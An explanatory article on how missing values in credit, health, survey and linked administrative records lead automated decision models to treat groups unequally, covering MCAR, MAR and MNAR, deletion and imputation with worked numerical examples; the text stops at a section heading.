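# How unevenly missing data leads to discriminatory automated decisions

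## What missing data is and how automated decisions depend on records

Missing data are values that a dataset has a place for but does not contain, such as the answer to a question someone skipped on a form or the result of a medical test that nobody ordered. Statisticians have worked on the problem for most of a century, mainly to keep gaps from distorting surveys and clinical trials. Gaps can also affect individuals directly when banks, hospitals, welfare agencies and police forces use statistical models to make decisions about them, because these models use only what is in the record. If one group's records have more gaps than another's, or gaps with different causes, the two groups can receive different decisions even when the people themselves do not differ.

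### One loan application

A woman applies online for a car loan. She enters her age, address and employer but leaves her annual income blank. The lender requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. The bureau finds only one closed account, which is too little to calculate a score. More of her history may sit in a "fragment file" that the bureau has failed to match to her main one. Her row in the lender's database now has two blanks, income and credit score.

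The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) estimates that 9.8 percent of American adults had a credit file but no score in December 2020, 5.9 percent because their files had no recent activity and 3.9 percent because their files contained too little information. These figures come from one commercially available scoring model, and other models might score some of the same files. Another 2.7 percent of adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record at all. The report also cut the agency's earlier estimate of adults without a record in 2010 from 11.0 to 5.8 percent. That estimate was too high mainly because its sample left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

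The applicant's row goes to a model that the lender trained on past loans. Each past loan had features, which are the facts known at application, and a label recording whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm searched for the formula whose predictions came closest, on average, to the labels. Most such algorithms accept only numbers, so the lender's staff first had to handle every blank by deleting the row, filling in an estimate, or marking the value as missing. The software must also handle the new applicant's two blanks, but deleting her row would mean giving her no answer. It then computes her probability of default and compares it with a cutoff.

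### Four things that can be missing

If a loan applicant's income is not recorded, a feature value is missing. If the lender refused the applicant, the label is missing, because nobody will learn whether that person would have repaid, however complete the application was. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this situation from a harder one, in which the training data contain neither the features nor the outcomes of refused applicants. The German credit dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, is an example of the harder case, since it covers only people whose loans a bank had approved. People who never applied are also absent from the dataset.

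The group attribute can also be missing. A lender that does not know its applicants' race can still make decisions, but neither the lender nor an outside auditor can directly compare outcomes by race. Studies usually examine one kind of missing data and assume the other kinds do not occur. For example, in *Fairness without Imputation*, Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022) examined missing features in a survey of American high-school students, but dropped every student whose race or test score was missing.

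### Gaps in training and gaps at decision time

Missing values in the training data make the model itself less accurate. Suppose that low earners who repaid their loans rarely stated their income, and that the lender deleted incomplete rows. The model is then trained on few examples of reliable low earners, so its estimates are worse for all later applicants like them, including those who complete the form. A value missing at decision time affects the score of that particular applicant. An applicant who leaves her income blank gets a score that rests partly on a guess, even if the model is sound and its training data was complete.

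Trouble can also come from a mismatch between the two stages. A developer may keep quiet about the average that filled the blanks in training, since publishing it can leak private information, and the lender may then substitute the average of its own applicants. Jeong and colleagues bounded the damage for the case in which gaps are haphazard within each group. The difference between the two groups' average losses at decision time is at most

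difference in training + K × (p₀d₀ + p₁d₁),

where K is the largest possible loss on one person, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each group with the value missing, and d₀ and d₁ measure, from 0 to 1, how far the filled-in records at decision time depart from those in training.

This is an upper limit, and a mismatch can do less harm. But Jeong and colleagues also constructed an example that reaches it. One feature is missing for everybody, nobody would default, and the model predicts default whenever the feature is 0.5 or more. In training, every missing value is filled in with 0, so the model makes no mistakes. At decision time, a different rule fills in 1 for one group and 0 for the other, so the model wrongly predicts default for everyone in the first group while still being right about everyone in the second.

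### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

What a gap does depends heavily on why it is there. The usual vocabulary goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, who asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. Let X be the applicant's income, Z the facts that the lender has recorded for everyone, and M a variable that equals 1 if income is missing and 0 if it is present. (Some authors code it the other way round.)

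Income is missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on what the person earns or on anything else in the file, so that P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1). For example, income is MCAR if the only gaps come from a scanner that loses one income page in fifty, regardless of whose page it is.

A value X is missing at random (MAR) if P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1 | Z), meaning that once the recorded facts Z are known, the chance that X is missing does not depend on X itself. Suppose a lender's branch form requires an income, but its website lets applicants skip the question, and they skip it equally often at every level of pay. If the lender records which form each person used, the gaps are systematic, but the recorded facts account for the whole pattern. Enders (2022) notes in *Applied Missing Data Analysis* that the name misleads many readers because such gaps are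 systematic. Enders simulated data on pain patients and deleted half of their depression scores. The chance of deletion was about 16 percent for patients with a strong sense of control over their pain and 84 percent for those with a weak one. The remaining complete records were no longer representative, but among patients with the same sense of control, deleted and surviving depression scores had the same distribution.

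A value of X is missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that it is missing still depends on X after accounting for Z. A common example is applicants who leave the income box empty because their pay is low. Goel and colleagues point out that when a variable's value causes its own absence, no amount of incomplete data is enough to recover the variable's distribution.

The terminology has changed since Rubin's 1976 paper, which did not use the phrase "missing completely at random" and defined MAR only for the pattern of gaps that had occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) document in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. The stricter version matters more to a lender, whose model will be applied to new applicants with new patterns of gaps.

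The categories MCAR, MAR and MNAR also apply when the missing data is a person's group membership. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) applies them to job applicants who may choose whether to supply demographic data for fairness monitoring. If better-educated applicants volunteer this data more often, and education is recorded, the gaps can be MAR. If members of a group withhold it because they belong to that group, the gaps are MNAR. The paper describes MCAR as nearly impossible in this setting.

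### Why the records cannot settle the question

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records except for income. Sixty stated their income, half low and half high, and forty left it blank. If the incomes are missing at random (MAR), about twenty of the forty should have low incomes and twenty high, the same split as among the sixty. If only low earners skip the question, all forty have low incomes, but the lender's database is the same in both cases.

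Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this ambiguity is general. Any model of incomplete data specifies how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the recorded values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given everything else. The recorded data give no direct evidence about the missing values, so that last part of an MNAR model comes from its assumptions. A researcher can replace it with the MAR assumption that people with the same recorded values have the same distribution of missing values, whatever their pattern of gaps. The new model fits the recorded data exactly as well as the old one but predicts different missing values.

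Recorded data can refute MCAR, for instance if website applicants leave income blank five times as often as branch applicants. An analyst who assumes a particular family of models can also test MAR within that family, though the result is only as reliable as the assumption. Otherwise, testing MAR requires finding the missing values elsewhere, such as in the tax records of people who left income blank. Jeong and colleagues write that most missing patterns in the real world are MNAR. That is plausible for facts that people prefer to hide, but incomplete records alone could not establish it.

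### Haphazard in each group, patterned in the whole

The definitions so far apply to a whole dataset, but questions of fairness concern the groups inside it. Jeong and colleagues proved (Lemma 1) that gaps can be MCAR within every group but not in the population as a whole, or the reverse. Their proof uses two invented populations, which the table restates as counts for 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, whose income is either low or high.

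| Population | Group | Low earners with income missing | High earners with income missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR within groups only | A | 45 of 450 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| | B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| | Everyone | 90 of 500 (18%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| MCAR overall only | A | 200 of 250 (80%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| | B | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| | Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

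When the gaps are MCAR only within groups, group B is richer and has a larger share of its incomes missing. Of the 500 incomes on file, 90 are high. A lender that filled each blank with the most common recorded value would enter "low" for 405 high earners in group B and 5 in group A, even though the blanks within each group occurred entirely by chance. If the lender has group membership on file, these gaps are MAR, and it can fill in the blanks for each group separately. Otherwise, the gaps are MNAR.

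When incomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) in the pooled data but not within each group, even someone who knew every missing income would find no problem in the pooled figures. In one example, low earners in group A omit their income twice as often as high earners, while high earners in group B omit it three times as often as low earners. Among people with recorded incomes, 75 percent of group A and 33 percent of group B are high earners, although the true share is 50 percent in both groups.

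Such an exact balance would be rare. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, describe a less contrived way for a similar problem to arise. Whether MAR holds depends on which variables are included in the analysis, and adding a fully recorded variable can break it. This can happen if the added variable has two separate causes, one related to the missing value and the other to whether that value is missing. Among people with the same value of the added variable, the two causes are then correlated. In data on changes in sexual identity among Stockholm residents, their results indicated that income should be left out, and including it moved the estimated effects towards zero. Income level is also one of the attributes auditors use to compare groups.

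### Measuring how a group fares

Suppose the lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, here for refusal. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have repaid, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who would have defaulted. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. Demographic parity, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists among the standard measures, is a separate requirement that selection rates be equal across groups. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent chance of default do default, and likewise for every other score.

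A model can meet one of these requirements and fail others. Suppose groups A and B have 200 applicants each, of whom 40 in A and 100 in B would default, and the model flags 20 percent of the repayers and 75 percent of the defaulters in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the model flags 62 people in A and 95 in B, so the selection rates differ, at 31 and 47.5 percent. The flag is also not calibrated, because 48 percent of flagged applicants in A would default, compared with 79 percent in B. Selection rates require only the decisions and the group attribute, but error rates and calibration also require the labels, which are missing for applicants the lender refused.

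Whether a false positive or a false negative harms someone depends on the decision. When a lender predicts default, a false positive means a creditworthy applicant is refused a loan, while in a programme that offers extra care to the patients it flags, a false negative leaves a sick person without help. Jeong and colleagues call a model discriminatory whenever its average loss differs between groups, a technical usage that doesn't determine whether the model is unlawful.

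Data that is missing non-randomly does not necessarily harm any group. If low earners skip the income box but the model doesn't use income, no decision changes. If a credit bureau's files lack the old debts of people who recently moved to the country, a model that counts debts will rate those people as safer than they are, which helps them when they apply. Random gaps can still harm one group more than others. A scanner that loses pages by chance will do the most damage to the group that more often applies on paper.

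## Why some groups have more gaps in their records

Few gaps in real records affect people at random, as those caused by a faulty scanner would. Before a fact can reach a model, a person has to use a service that keeps records, staff have to ask the question or order the test, the person has to answer, and software has to file the result under the right name. Groups can differ at every step. The same cause can also produce different types of missingness. If people without insurance miss check-ups, the gaps can be MAR in a database that lists each patient's insurance and MNAR in one that does not. Most measurements of these gaps come from American health care, where researchers can compare a hospital's records with the claims that insurers received for the same patients.

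### Unequal access to services

People who rarely see a doctor have less information in their medical records. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients whose records contain no annual check-up results because their insurance does not cover the check-up. Long journeys to hospital and inflexible working hours can have the same effect. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Conderino and colleagues, who found that conditions reported by patients who had delayed care or struggled to pay for it were often missing from their medical records.

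Access to technology also affects whose records have gaps. All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, collects health records from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Most records come from the hospital or clinic that enrolled the volunteer, but some volunteers transfer their own. According to *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data*, the 19,703 people who did so were more often White than the other participants (76 against 52 percent) and more often insured (97 against 93 percent). Their records covered 15.3 years on average, compared with 12.3 for the others. Part of that difference may come from the method of transfer, since volunteers can choose which institutions to include.

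These gaps are MAR if recorded facts such as insurance and address fully explain who stays away. They are MNAR if people also stay away because they feel well or fear a diagnosis, since the missing results then differ from the recorded ones.

### Care split between providers

A patient who uses three unconnected health systems leaves part of her history in each. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, studied one network of providers in Florida and measured how much of its patients' care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, appeared in its records. For each adult, they divided the number of outpatient visits in the network's records by the number in the insurance claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two. The mean was 20 percent, and 92 percent of patients scored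 below 50 percent. They left out patients with no recorded visits during the year, so the mean for all patients would probably be lower.

Such gaps make people look healthier than they are. The network's records understated patients' scores on the Charlson index, a standard measure of serious illness. The average shortfall was 2.24 points for patients with less than 10% of their care captured and 0.34 points for those with at least 80% captured.

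Lee and colleagues treated a record as adequate if it captured at least 30 percent of a patient's care. By their counts, 28 percent of Black patients, 25 percent of White patients and 17 percent of Hispanic patients had adequate records, although their text describes White patients as better covered than Black patients. Among commercially insured patients in Louisiana, however, Hispanic patients had the highest share of adequate records, and fewer than 20 percent of Black patients had one. A developer therefore cannot assume that the same group has the most fragmented care in every state or insurance plan.

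A larger comparison points to income and education more than race. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, matched the health records of 246,128 participants to claims held by a company whose data cover more than 80 percent of Americans. Across both sources, 59 percent of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions fell in months when only one source showed any activity for that patient. After adjusting for age, illness, insurance and other characteristics, the researchers found that claims exceeded health records by more for participants with lower incomes and less education. The difference was also larger for Hispanic participants, by 20 to 33 entries in each category of data, but race made little difference. Rural participants had relatively more in their health records, perhaps because they have fewer providers to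 choose from.

Care received elsewhere is hard to classify because a hospital often does not know it took place. Grzenda and Widge (2023), in *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry*, point out that a record without a diagnosis may mean that the patient is well or that another provider made the diagnosis. If patients go to different places for different problems, such as a separate clinic for mental health, the gaps are missing not at random (MNAR).

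### Tests that staff order less often

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, staff ordered a complete blood count at 69.6 percent of White patients' visits and 60.5 percent of Black patients' visits. But the White patients were older on average, and triage nurses had rated their cases as more urgent. When the researchers paired visits by patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

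After matching, staff also ordered blood cultures, which detect infections in the bloodstream, more often for White patients (10.3 percent) than for Black patients (9.5 percent), a similar difference. They ordered troponin tests, which check for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3 percent) than for White patients (17.2 percent). The Michigan results were close to the Boston ones, and leaving out the triage score, which may itself reflect bias, changed little. Chang and colleagues had no data on why staff ordered or omitted a test.

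The pattern did not appear in intensive care at the same Boston hospital. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied who received a blood lactate test among 15,601 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment, Black patients had 19 percent higher odds than White patients of a test on the first day. The researchers found no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients or for people with limited English. Over the whole stay, women had about 6 percent fewer lactate tests per day than men, and privately insured patients had about 7 percent more than others. Guidelines make lactate central to diagnosing septic shock, so staff may have less discretion over testing than in an emergency department.

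Guidelines can also create gaps. Jeanselme and colleagues describe a rule that calls for a test only when a patient has the "standard" symptoms, which researchers established by studying mostly one group. One of their examples is heart disease, which researchers long studied mainly in men. Staff who follow the rule will test fewer people from a group whose symptoms differ. If the symptoms are recorded, these gaps are MAR. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that impression, the gaps are MNAR.

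### Forms that fit some lives badly

The US High School Longitudinal Study followed more than 23,000 students from 944 schools, starting in ninth grade, and also surveyed their parents. Jeong and colleagues compared the gaps in data for White and Asian students with those for under-represented minority students, which they defined as Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students. In the parent survey, the rate of missing values was generally 6 to 7 percentage points higher for minority students. On questions about a second caregiver, the difference was about 15 points.

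| Item | Missing, White and Asian students | Missing, minority students | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's identification with mathematics | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| Student's plan to take advanced calculus | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 |
| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0% | 20.1% | 6.1 |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% | 7.0 |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% | 15.2 |

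Jeong and colleagues attribute the large gap in the last row to single-parent families, which are more common among the minority students. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the groups also differ by 7 points on the same question about the first caregiver. Household structure may account for roughly the remaining 8 points. Boys and girls, who grow up in much the same mix of households, differed by only about one point on the second caregiver's education.

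When a form asks for the education of two caregivers, a child with one parent will have a blank because there is no second caregiver. The categories MCAR, MAR and MNAR describe values that exist but were not recorded, so they do not properly apply here. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) classes such blanks as "missing by design" and notes that analysts can allow for them when the reason is known. But if the form does not ask how many caregivers a child has, analysts cannot tell this blank from one left by a parent who skipped the question.

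A form's language and format can prevent some people from completing it. All of Us surveys its participants about their access to health care, including their reasons for delaying it. *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care* describes the survey as electronic and available in English and Spanish. According to *Healthcare experiences and the cycle of genomic healthcare disparities*, the people who completed it were more often White, better educated and richer than the programme's participants as a whole. If people with the worst access to care are the least likely to answer, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

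### Records that fail to match

When software fails to recognise that two records belong to the same person, everything in the second record goes missing. This happened to the loan applicant whose credit history sat in a fragment file. Without a shared identity number, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which change more often for some people than for others. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage* reports that men were more likely than women to be matched correctly, mainly because women more often change their surname at marriage. Of the people the software failed to match correctly, 65 percent had completely different surnames in the two records. People whose gender was recorded as "X" or unknown were also less likely to be matched correctly, partly because some systems accept only male or female.

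*Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* describes how researchers matched 220,864 mental health records in England, only 50.4 percent of the data set, to the 2011 census. Match rates were lowest among young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. In Brazil, the share of birth records that researchers could match to a large national cohort rose from 39.4 percent in 2001 to 80.2 percent in 2015. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* reports that the people they matched tended to be better educated, more urban and more often White. A review of child maltreatment research, *Leveraging Administrative Data to Better Understand and Address Child Maltreatment*, warns that matching errors can make the needs of minority families look smaller than they are.

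Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, tested matching software on 62,000 human-reviewed pairs of records from four Indiana databases. The software found 70 to 97 percent of true matches across age groups. For race, the lowest figure is 85 percent in the paper's abstract but 58 percent in its results. These ranges overstate the differences between groups because they also include differences between databases. In the newborn screening data, for example, performance was fairly similar across race, ethnicity and sex. Accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting fields. One gap can therefore lead to others, because a record without an address is harder to match, and a failed match leaves out many more facts.

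Unequal matching does not always distort statistics. In the English study, reweighting the matched records to represent everyone made a negligible difference to estimates of mortality. But if a person's record failed to match, reweighting does not help her when a model makes a decision about her.

Data missing because records failed to match are missing at random (MAR) if age, district and other recorded facts explain the failures. The data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the failures depend on an unrecorded change of name or address, and people who make such changes also differ in the facts that are missing.

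### Refusal to answer

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that members of protected groups are more reluctant to give information that others could use against them. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and the evidence is thinner than for the other causes. People refuse some questions more than others. *Relative predictive value of sociodemographic factors for chronic diseases* gives figures for 372,050 All of Us participants, of whom 1.3 percent chose "prefer not to answer" for sexual orientation and 0.1 percent for sex. These figures do not show which groups refused or why.

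Blanks on sensitive questions can also have more mundane causes. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* reports that when clinics in a registry of children with arthritis tracked down missing race and ethnicity data, the recovered entries were more often Hispanic or "Other" than those already on file. This is evidence against MCAR and suggests MNAR, but the rate of missing data also differed between clinics that entered data by hand and those that did so electronically. Refusals are MNAR when people withhold an answer because of what it is. If members of a group refuse because they distrust the organisation, whatever their answers would be, the gaps can be MAR, provided that group membership is recorded.

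### Equal rates, different reasons

Two groups can have the same number of missing values for different reasons, so comparing the counts is not enough. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In each group, 30 patients would have a high result on a blood test, but 40 are never tested. In group A, doctors skip the test for patients who look well, and only 2 of the 40 untested patients would have had a high result. In group B, the laboratory closes before many patients finish work, so the untested patients resemble the tested ones, and 12 of the 40 would have had a high result.

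Both groups are missing 40 percent of their results, but group A looks sicker because 28 of its 60 recorded results are high, compared with 18 of 60 in group B. If the hospital assumes that untested patients are healthy, it overlooks 2 sick people in group A and 12 in group B. If it assumes that they resemble tested patients, it is right about group B but expects about 19 high results among the untested patients in group A, where there are only 2.

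Counting the blanks in a record does not show how old the recorded values are. Jeanselme and colleagues examined 67 laboratory tests for 36,296 intensive-care patients. On their first day, Black patients had results for an average of 40.9 different tests and other patients for 40.5, so their records were about equally complete. But staff placed fewer orders for Black patients, 5.2 compared with 5.9, so their latest results were probably older. Women and publicly insured patients also had fewer orders than men and privately insured patients, though the number of different tests was similar.

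### When disadvantaged people have fuller records

Disadvantage can also add to a record. People in poorer health use more services and so can have more data on file, which *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) calls "informative presence bias". But more data does not always mean fewer blanks. In the intensive-care study, patients who died within about a week had more test orders on their first day than survivors (7.6 compared with 5.7) but results for fewer different tests (37.2 compared with 40.8).

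Public programmes also keep detailed records on the people they serve. Yang and colleagues found that Medicaid patients were the most consistently well represented in insurance claims relative to their health records. Because they modelled only the difference between the two sources, the result could reflect unusually full claims, unusually sparse health records, or both. Uninsured participants appeared to have relatively full health records, but they generate few claims for comparison.

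A low-income patient can have a sparse file at the hospital and a full one at the public insurer, and a model's prediction about her depends on which file it uses. Welfare agencies likewise know more about families who rely on public services than about families who pay for private ones. A fuller file may help someone when a model is used to select people for extra medical care, but it can count against them when a model is used to select people for investigation.

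## Deleting incomplete records and filling in missing values

Developers usually handle missing values in training data by complete-case analysis, which deletes every record that has one, or by imputation, which replaces each one with an estimate. They often treat the choice as routine preparation. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine-learning papers on clinical applications. Of those papers, 65 percent mentioned missing data, 24 percent examined how their handling of it affected their conclusions, and fewer than 10 percent stated their assumptions about its causes.

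Some software deletes incomplete data by default. *Missing the missing values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2021) looked at four open-source libraries for measuring or reducing unfairness. Two deleted incomplete rows, one deleted every column with gaps, and one expected data with no gaps.

### What deletion does to a group

Suppose a lender has the records of 1,000 past borrowers from one group, of whom 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. The records of 400 repayers and 20 defaulters are incomplete. If the lender deletes them, 400 repayers and 180 defaulters remain, so the group's repayment rate appears to be 69 percent instead of 80. A second group also has a true repayment rate of 80 percent, but 10 percent of its repayers and 10 percent of its defaulters have incomplete records, so deleting them doesn't change the rate. A model trained on the remaining records will rate the first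 group as riskier if it uses group membership or a feature that closely tracks it, such as postcode. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 25 percent, it will refuse a typical applicant from the first group, whose predicted risk is 31 percent, and approve one from the second, whose predicted risk is 20 percent.

Deletion can also favour a group. If the incomplete records had belonged to 20 repayers and 100 defaulters, the apparent repayment rate would have risen to 89 percent.

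Small differences between groups in how often data is missing can add up when a model uses many features. If each of ten features is missing for 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, and the gaps are independent, deleting incomplete records leaves 60 percent of the first group's records and 35 percent of the second's. The losses are smaller when the gaps fall in the same records. In the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods, about 6 percent of records lack an occupation, 6 percent a type of employer and 2 percent a native country, but only 7.4 percent lack at least one of the three.

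Deleting the incomplete columns keeps everyone in the data but removes information about all of them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this with decision trees that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Removing age, fare and port of embarkation hardly changed accuracy. It cut the difference in predicted survival between first-class and other passengers from 35 to 17 percentage points, but raised the difference between women and men from 67 to 90 points, presumably because the trees had fewer other features to rely on.

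### When deletion does no harm

The model's predictions can still be right even though deletion lowers the repayment rate in the lender's data from 80 to 69 percent. Suppose that 525 of the 1,000 borrowers are retired and 500 of those repaid, while 300 of the 475 working borrowers repaid. Retired people often leave the employer box blank, so 80 percent of their records are incomplete, both among those who repaid and among those who defaulted. All the working borrowers' records are complete. Deletion then removes 400 repayers and 20 defaulters, as before. Of the 105 retired borrowers who remain, 100 repaid, which is the same 95 percent rate as among all 525. The rate for working borrowers is still 63 percent. A model that uses retirement as a feature therefore makes the same predictions with or without the deleted records.

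To see when this holds in general, let X be a person's features, Y the label, and M a variable that equals 1 if the record has a gap and 0 if it is complete. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, M = 0) = P(Y | X) × P(M = 0 | X, Y) / P(M = 0 | X).

If the chance that a record has a missing value depends on the features but not on the outcome once the features are known, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and cancel. The complete records then show the same relation between features and outcome as the full data. A regression fitted to them approaches the true relation as the data grow (it is consistent), provided its formula can match that relation (it is correctly specified).

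This condition does not correspond to any one of the categories MCAR, MAR and MNAR. If low earners hide their incomes, the gaps are missing not at random (MNAR), but deletion does not distort the regression as long as repayers and defaulters with the same features hide their incomes equally often. If a lender's staff chase missing documents only after a borrower defaults, the gaps depend on a recorded label and can be missing at random (MAR), yet deletion makes borrowers look worse than they are. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that deletion is inappropriate for all six of their datasets because a statistical test rejected MCAR in each. Their warning is sound for averages such as the repayment rate but too strict for a model that predicts an outcome from features.

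Deletion can again distort the predictions if the lender is not allowed to use age or retirement as a feature, because the gaps then depend on something outside the model that is related to repayment. If the true relation is curved and the model is a straight line, the line will fit best where complete records are most common, and less well for the group with many gaps. Deletion also makes estimates less precise. In the example, it raises the standard error of the retired borrowers' repayment rate from 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

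### Filling every blank with the same value

The simplest form of imputation fills each blank with the mean of the recorded values, or with the mode (the most common value) if the feature is categorical. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the person's other features. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the most similar records and uses their average or most common value. Multiple imputation fills each blank several times with different plausible values and combines the results.

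Jeong and colleagues worked out how the error of the simplest method differs between two groups, 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 assumes that one feature is missing completely at random (MCAR) within each group and that no other feature helps to predict it, so every blank gets the same constant, a. If group s has mean mₛ and variance Varₛ, the average squared error on its blanks is

(a − mₛ)² + Varₛ.

Let p₀ and p₁ be each group's share of all the missing entries, so that p₀ + p₁ = 1. The constant with the smallest error over all the blanks is the mean of the missing values, p₀m₀ + p₁m₁. It lies p₁(m₁ − m₀) away from group 0's mean and p₀(m₁ − m₀) away from group 1's. Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives (p₁² − p₀²)(m₁ − m₀)² + (Var₀ − Var₁). Because the shares add up to 1, p₁² − p₀² equals p₁ − p₀, and the gap in error is

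|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + (Var₀ − Var₁)|.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, with mean incomes of 50 and 30 thousand dollars and equal variances. Income is missing for 10 percent of A and 40 percent of B, so A has 100 of the 500 blanks and B has 400. The single fill-in value that minimizes mean squared error across the blanks is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34. With that value, the mean squared error is 240 higher for group A than for group B, which is the difference in their shares of the blanks (0.6) times the squared difference in their mean incomes (400).

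But a lender that uses ordinary mean imputation will fill in 42 rather than 34, because it averages the incomes it has on file, 900 from A and 600 from B. The table gives the squared error that each constant adds to the variance within each group.

| Value filled in | What it is the mean of | Added error, group A | Added error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Missing incomes | 256 | 16 |
| 40 | All incomes | 100 | 100 |
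| 42 | Recorded incomes | 64 | 144 |

If the lender fills in 42, its estimates are worse for group B than for the other group. Filling in 34 has the opposite effect. The mean of the missing incomes is close to the average income of the group with the most blanks, while the mean of the recorded incomes is close to that of the group with the most complete records. Jeong and colleagues describe the best constant to fill in as the population mean, which would be 40 here, but their proof gives the mean of the missing incomes.

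Unequal variances can reverse the comparison again. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 in group A and 10 in group B, filling in 42 gives total errors of 464 for A and 244 for B. Incomes in group A are harder to guess whatever constant is used.

### Whom an overestimate helps

Squared error is the same whether a guess is too high or too low by a given amount, but the direction of an error can matter more to an applicant than its size. Filling in 42 overstates the missing incomes in group B by 12 on average and understates those in group A by 8. If the lender counts income in an applicant's favour, this improves the chances of a loan for people in group B who left the box blank and reduces them for those in group A, even though the lender estimates B's incomes less accurately. However, getting a loan benefits only applicants who can repay it.

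A welfare agency that used the same figures would harm group B. If its programme had an income ceiling of 35, filling in 42 would disqualify everyone who left their income blank, although the missing incomes in group B average 30. Filling in 34 would qualify all these applicants, including people in group A who earn far more than the ceiling.

Filled-in values also affect people whose records are complete. In the lender's training data, 500 borrowers whose incomes average 34 now appear to earn 42. If lower earners default more often, people listed at 42 will default more often than true earners of 42 do, and a flexible model will learn that higher rate. An applicant who truthfully states an income of 42 then gets a worse score than she should. A missingness indicator, which marks filled-in values, can let the model distinguish these borrowers from true earners of 42.

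### Filling in each group separately

The lender could instead fill in each group's own mean, 50 for group A and 30 for group B. Jeong and colleagues suggest this when the groups' means differ greatly, provided that treating the groups differently is legal and ethical. If values are missing by chance within each group, the filled-in values are right on average for both.

Jeanselme and colleagues proved that the same step can make a group's data worse when the gaps are not haphazard. Filling in a group's own recorded mean adds a squared error of (r − u)², where r is the mean of the group's recorded values and u is the mean of its missing ones. Filling in the mean of everybody's recorded values, o, adds (o − u)². The group-specific method therefore does worse whenever the missing values lie closer to the overall mean than to the group's own. Their Theorem 4.2 states this condition in terms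 of how strongly a value is related to its being on file, because

r − u = ρσ / √(α(1 − α)),

where α is the share of the group's values on file, σ is their true standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between a value and its being on file.

One of their examples is a clinic whose staff weigh only patients who seem underweight. Suppose the recorded weights average 60 kg in one group and 75 kg over all patients, while the group's unrecorded weights average 72 kg. Filling in the group's missing weights with the group mean would make them 12 kg too low on average, while using the overall mean would make them only 3 kg too high. If the unrecorded weights had averaged 62 kg, the group mean would have been closer. The clinic's records are identical in both cases, so the clinic cannot tell from them which mean to use.

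Jeanselme and colleagues also simulated 101,000 people, including a minority group of 1,000 in whom the illness presented differently, and removed half the values of one feature from part of the population. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one. When values were removed at random from the minority, filling the gaps with the overall mean instead of the group mean changed the minority's AUC by more than 0.1, and the group mean left the smallest difference between groups. When high values of a feature were more likely to be missing, the overall mean recovered the minority's values more accurately. Multiple imputation, a more sophisticated method, followed a similar pattern.

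### Best guesses remove extreme values

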